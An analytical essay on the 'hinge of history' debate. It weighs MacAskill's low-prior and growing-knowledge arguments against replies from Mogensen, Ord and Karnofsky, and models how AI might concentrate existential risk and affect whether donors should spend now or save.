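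Knowledge matters because people can waste a great opportunity by misunderstanding it. In one of MacAskill's examples, a donor has a 60% chance of finding the right use for some money. The right use is worth 1 unit and any other is worth nothing. If a later person would have an 80% chance, the donor should pass the money on, and should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do so. But this assumes that the later person will still have the opportunity. If the chance of that is below 75%, the donor should act now, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

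### Comparing the centuries of a long peril

MacAskill doesn't calculate how the centuries within a time of perils compare, but a little algebra gives an answer. If the peril lasts N centuries, with risks r_1 to r_N, humanity's chance of surviving all of them is

P = (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_N)

If people cut the risk in century k by a fraction f, the factor (1 − r_k) grows by f r_k. The chance of surviving the whole peril therefore rises by

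P × f r_k/(1 − r_k)

P and f are the same whichever century people make safer, so centuries differ only in r_k/(1 − r_k), the odds of catastrophe in that century. Equally dangerous centuries therefore matter equally, wherever they come in the sequence. A century with a 20% risk has odds of 0.25 and matters about 25 times as much as a century with a 1% risk, which has odds of about 0.01. The table applies the formula to a four-century period of peril, which humanity has a 68% chance of surviving.

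| Risk in the century | Rise in the chance of surviving the peril if people cut that risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.07 |

Reducing the risk earlier also makes humanity more likely to be alive during the remaining perilous centuries, but this adds little value if a very long safe period follows.

The comparison looks different to people who have already survived part of the dangerous period. Suppose the period lasts five centuries, with a 20% risk of extinction in each. If people in the first century cut their own century's risk by a tenth, they raise humanity's chance of reaching safety by 0.8 percentage points. People in the fifth century raise it by 2 points by doing the same, because they have no later dangers to survive. By MacAskill's definition the fifth century is more influential, because he counts the chance that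 humanity never gets there separately, as a reason to discount the future. But if a donor today leaves money for the fifth century, there is only a 41% chance that anyone will be alive to spend it. The expected gain is therefore 41% of 2 points, or 0.8, so the two centuries are equally good times for this donor's money to be spent.

The ratio of 25 also assumes that a given effort removes the same fraction of the risk in each century. If it instead removes one percentage point in either century, the century with a 20% risk matters only 1.24 times as much as the one with a 1% risk. People might also be much better at reducing risk later. If $1 billion would cut this century's 20% risk by a thousandth but a later century's 1% risk by a tenth, spending it in the later century would do about four times as much for humanity's survival.

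### How AI could concentrate the peril

If humanity faces twenty equally dangerous centuries, we have no more reason to call this one the hinge of history than any of the others. MacAskill argues that donors have a reason to save whether the most influential time is a century or a thousand years away, so the difference hardly matters to them.

AI matters to the argument because it could make the peril short, either by providing lasting protection or by bringing later dangers forward. Forethought thinks AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Suppose that without AI humanity would face ten centuries with a 5% risk of extinction in each, or about 40% in total. Cutting one century's risk by a tenth would raise humanity's chance of surviving all ten by 0.3 percentage points. If AI brought all these dangers into this century, the total risk would still be 40%, but cutting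 this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by 4 points, about 13 times as much.

A short period of high risk also weakens the case for saving money to spend later. Suppose that risk is 20% now and 1% two centuries from now, and that the effect of spending depends on its share of the world economy. Waiting would multiply the donor's share by seven, but the later century would matter only a twenty-fifth as much, so spending now would do more than three times as much good as waiting. If the later risk were 4%, waiting would be slightly better.

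However, a fast transition could leave people less able to use their influence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagines the technological and political changes since 1925 happening in ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the project to build it began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last just over a day. He also argues in his earlier chapter that rapid technological change makes long-term planning harder. A very fast transition might therefore be extremely pivotal but not very influential, unless people had prepared for it.

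### MacAskill's low prior

MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim has a very low prior probability. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone who will ever live. By the same reasoning, without any evidence of how funny a Scot is, their chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

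If humanity lasted a billion years and settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance of being among the million most influential people would be one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even with only 100 trillion future people, the chance would be one in 100 million.

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure its strength by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Raising the probability of the hinge claim from one in 100 million to one in ten would require a Bayes factor of about 10 million. The arguments for a time of perils or a value lock-in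 are informal and concern events that haven't happened, so MacAskill doubts that they could be nearly that strong.

He also finds the claim fishy. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but we still believe it when we see it. If the cards came out in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody had shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude they live at the most influential time in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Present events are more vivid than future ones, and people who want the world to do more about extinction have a motive to think the danger is high.

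People in other ages have also thought their own time was decisive. Over two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill suggested in a 2019 post that people who did not live at the most influential time might still have a 1% chance of seeing evidence that they did. Such evidence would have a Bayes factor of at most 100, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. After allowing for other ways in which the present is unusual, he put the probability that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%.

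Donors probably can't pass money on for more than about a thousand years, so they may need only the weaker claim that people now are among the most influential of the next thousand years. MacAskill considers this unlikely too. But if each of the next ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this one starts with a 10% chance, and ordinary evidence could raise that a lot.

His better objection to the weaker claim is that most reasons for thinking the present special apply equally to the next few centuries. The strongest reason, in his view, is that today's rapid economic growth can't last. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Such growth makes the present era very unusual, but it could still be fast in 2200. Another reason is that people live on a single planet, but that may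 remain true for thousands of years. Singling out this century requires a reason that won't apply to the next one, such as the arrival of transformative AI.

### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, starts from how little people knew in the past. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice. They thought slavery was natural and had no idea how long humanity might last. If they had wanted to help the distant future, we would rather they had passed their money on to us than spent it themselves.

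MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970, who could have done little about risks from AI or engineered diseases. He concludes that people have become more influential mainly because they have learned more, so future people should be even more influential. We still don't know how AI will develop, whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous good. We may also be badly wrong about morality, as people in 1600 were.

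MacAskill argues that this reasoning does not imply that every generation should save forever. He says spending will be better at some point, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

The argument is strong against someone who expects a long peril, because later generations would face similar dangers and understand them better. It is much weaker against someone who expects the AI transition to settle the future by 2060, because people in 2200 would be wiser but unable to change the result. Even then, people might do better to act a few years later in the transition, when they can study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

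### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill builds humanity's survival into the claim he criticises. MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will one day settle the stars. If we knew we were, we would also know that humanity would survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit, however, meant a time when survival was in doubt. Mogensen therefore restates the claim so that only the expected number of future people has to be astronomical.

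This greatly changes the prior. Let N be the number of people, in millions, alive now or in the future. If we knew N, our chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't, we should average 1/N over its possible values, which gives a very different result from dividing 1 by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow.

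1/E(N) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10^18) ≈ 1 in a million trillion

E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

The correct figure is more than ten trillion times higher, but nearly all of it comes from the case where humanity dies out now. If humanity survives, the prior is still one in a million trillion. MacAskill later amended his 2019 post to focus on this case, where people now are the most influential and an enormous future follows. Ord and others who expect humanity to survive also need a reply for that case, which Mogensen's correction doesn't provide.

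MacAskill could also compare us with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that this comparison can't guide donors, since nobody can send money back in time. He adds that MacAskill's own argument from growing knowledge implies that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is very unlikely under the self-sampling assumption.

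Mogensen also finds that argument unclear about whose beliefs determine expected value. MacAskill says we should use our own. But then the ignorance of people in 1600 would reduce only their ability to recognise how much good they could have done, not the amount itself. Mogensen considers repairing the argument by asking what those people would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, and then judging that choice by our beliefs.

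He has more trouble with the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping the values of a religion as direct spending. If investment meant anything people do for the sake of the distant future, all work to secure humanity's long-term survival would count as investment, and MacAskill's question would disappear.

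Even with a clear definition, a donor still needs to know whether spending or investing is better today. Mogensen imagines a case in which spending and investing have always been equally good and both have become more valuable over time. The rising value of spending would then give donors no reason to wait.

That is correct, but the two values aren't independent, because invested money does good only when someone spends it. If spending keeps becoming more useful, investing is better than spending now unless much of the money never reaches people who would use it well. Wars, thieves or trustees with other aims could easily have ruined a fund set up in 1600. A donor today has to ask whether a fund would survive the AI transition, and whether anyone would still need it afterwards.

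Other definitions of the hinge have problems too. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions from earlier writers and proposed another. They judged each by whether it centres on human agency, helps people make decisions and has implications for the use of resources. None fully met all three criteria.

### Ord's prior

Ord thinks MacAskill was wrong to treat all times as equally likely to be the most influential. Extinction and lock-in differ from most events because once either happens, it can't happen again later. Even if the chance is the same in every century that humanity reaches with its future still open, the event is more likely to happen in an earlier century than in a later one, because humanity may never reach the later one with its future still open.

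If nobody knows that chance, one approach is to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After n centuries without the event, the probability that it happens in the next century is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1. With that prior, the formula is 1/(2n + 2) and the probability for this century is 1 in 4,002.

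Ord would measure history in lives rather than centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he would count the coming century as a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. This raises the probability that it is the most influential century to about 5% by Laplace's rule and 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior, and ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%. Someone unsure which method to trust, with only 10% confidence in Ord's 5% and the rest in MacAskill's one in a million trillion, would still get an average of 0.5%, which is substantial.

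MacAskill calls Ord's proposal "a red herring" and objects that its results depend heavily on which group of people it covers. They also depend on the starting date. Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000 if we count centuries from the origin of the genus *Homo*, but about 1 in 5 if we count from the Industrial Revolution. MacAskill adds that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past, and that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful".

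There is good reason to treat extinction differently from funniness, because extinction prevents everything that would have come later, whereas a very funny person doesn't prevent a funnier one from being born. But Ord's prior concerns when a decisive event will happen, not whether anyone can influence it. A 5% chance that the future is settled this century therefore doesn't imply a 5% chance that people now can do more good than anyone who comes after them.

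In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries. Each century then starts with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for that launch. He puts the probability that this is the most important century at 15–30%, so he accepts that he needs evidence strong enough to raise the probability more than a hundredfold, which is demanding but far less than a factor of 10 million.

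### Is the low prior evidence against a risk peak?

A prior about influence gives little reason to doubt that risk is high now. In a 2019 post, MacAskill assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be about one in a billion per century to give those odds. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, about ten million times higher. If civilisation does last that long, either risk falls enormously or it was never close to 1%. The coincidence of living at a dangerous time is not enough reason to choose the second explanation, because researchers can study nuclear arsenals and AI systems directly but cannot count the people who will live over the next trillion years.

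Most of the coincidence comes from living so early in history, as Karnofsky also emphasises. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, a random one has about a one in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. Anyone who expects such a future already has to accept that we are among those first people. Given that, living in the most dangerous period is a much smaller coincidence, since about one in twenty of the people born so far is alive today.

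We also have good reasons to expect danger early. A young civilisation lives on one planet and encounters each powerful technology for the first time. MacAskill himself thinks humanity's small size and confinement to one planet should greatly raise the probability we give the hinge claim. The low prior is therefore weak evidence against a peak in risk near the start of a long history.

His doubts are stronger against the claim that people today can do the most good. The first generation to face a new technology has the least experience of reducing its dangers. Wishful thinking is also a more serious problem here, since people who work on AI risk want to believe that their work helps.

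Donors who prefer to save should have the same doubts. Someone who could turn $1 into $17,000 for people two centuries from now would be in an extraordinary position simply because of when they lived. Anyone who reasons as a random member of humanity should be suspicious of that opportunity too.

### How MacAskill's view changed

By 2022, MacAskill had moved away from his early scepticism. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of his book *What We Owe the Future*, interprets him as saying that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. By March 2025, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by a very rapid increase in AI abilities.

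He told 80,000 Hours that he had informally compared two ways of making predictions. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and that the present isn't special, and the other is to try to understand what is driving events. He found that people who used the second had better predicted the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. The evidence about AI had also improved, because researchers could now measure how well models did machine-learning research.

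This is a reasonable basis for changing his mind about AI, but a weaker one for conclusions about the distant future, because all these predictions concerned events over months or years. He regrets not having tested them more formally, and acknowledges that superforecasters don't share many of his present views.

His other reason sets the present apart from the next few centuries, which he had found no way to do in his earlier chapter. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and it can make that jump only once, so he expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. In August 2025, in the Forethought essay that predicts a large fall in long-run variance this century, he argued that people might already be able to take the first steps towards a permanent lock-in. A government that secured power for ten years could use that time to secure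 the next twenty, and then the next forty.

MacAskill has also become more optimistic about how much early work can achieve. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found them frustrating, because he expected such speculative ideas to have little effect. He now says he was wrong and calls that work enormously influential. But one success doesn't show that similar work on other problems will succeed, and the work may have influenced the debate without reducing the risk. He also doesn't think people already know what to aim for. Of a future in which humans live well alongside trillions of AI beings, he says, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."
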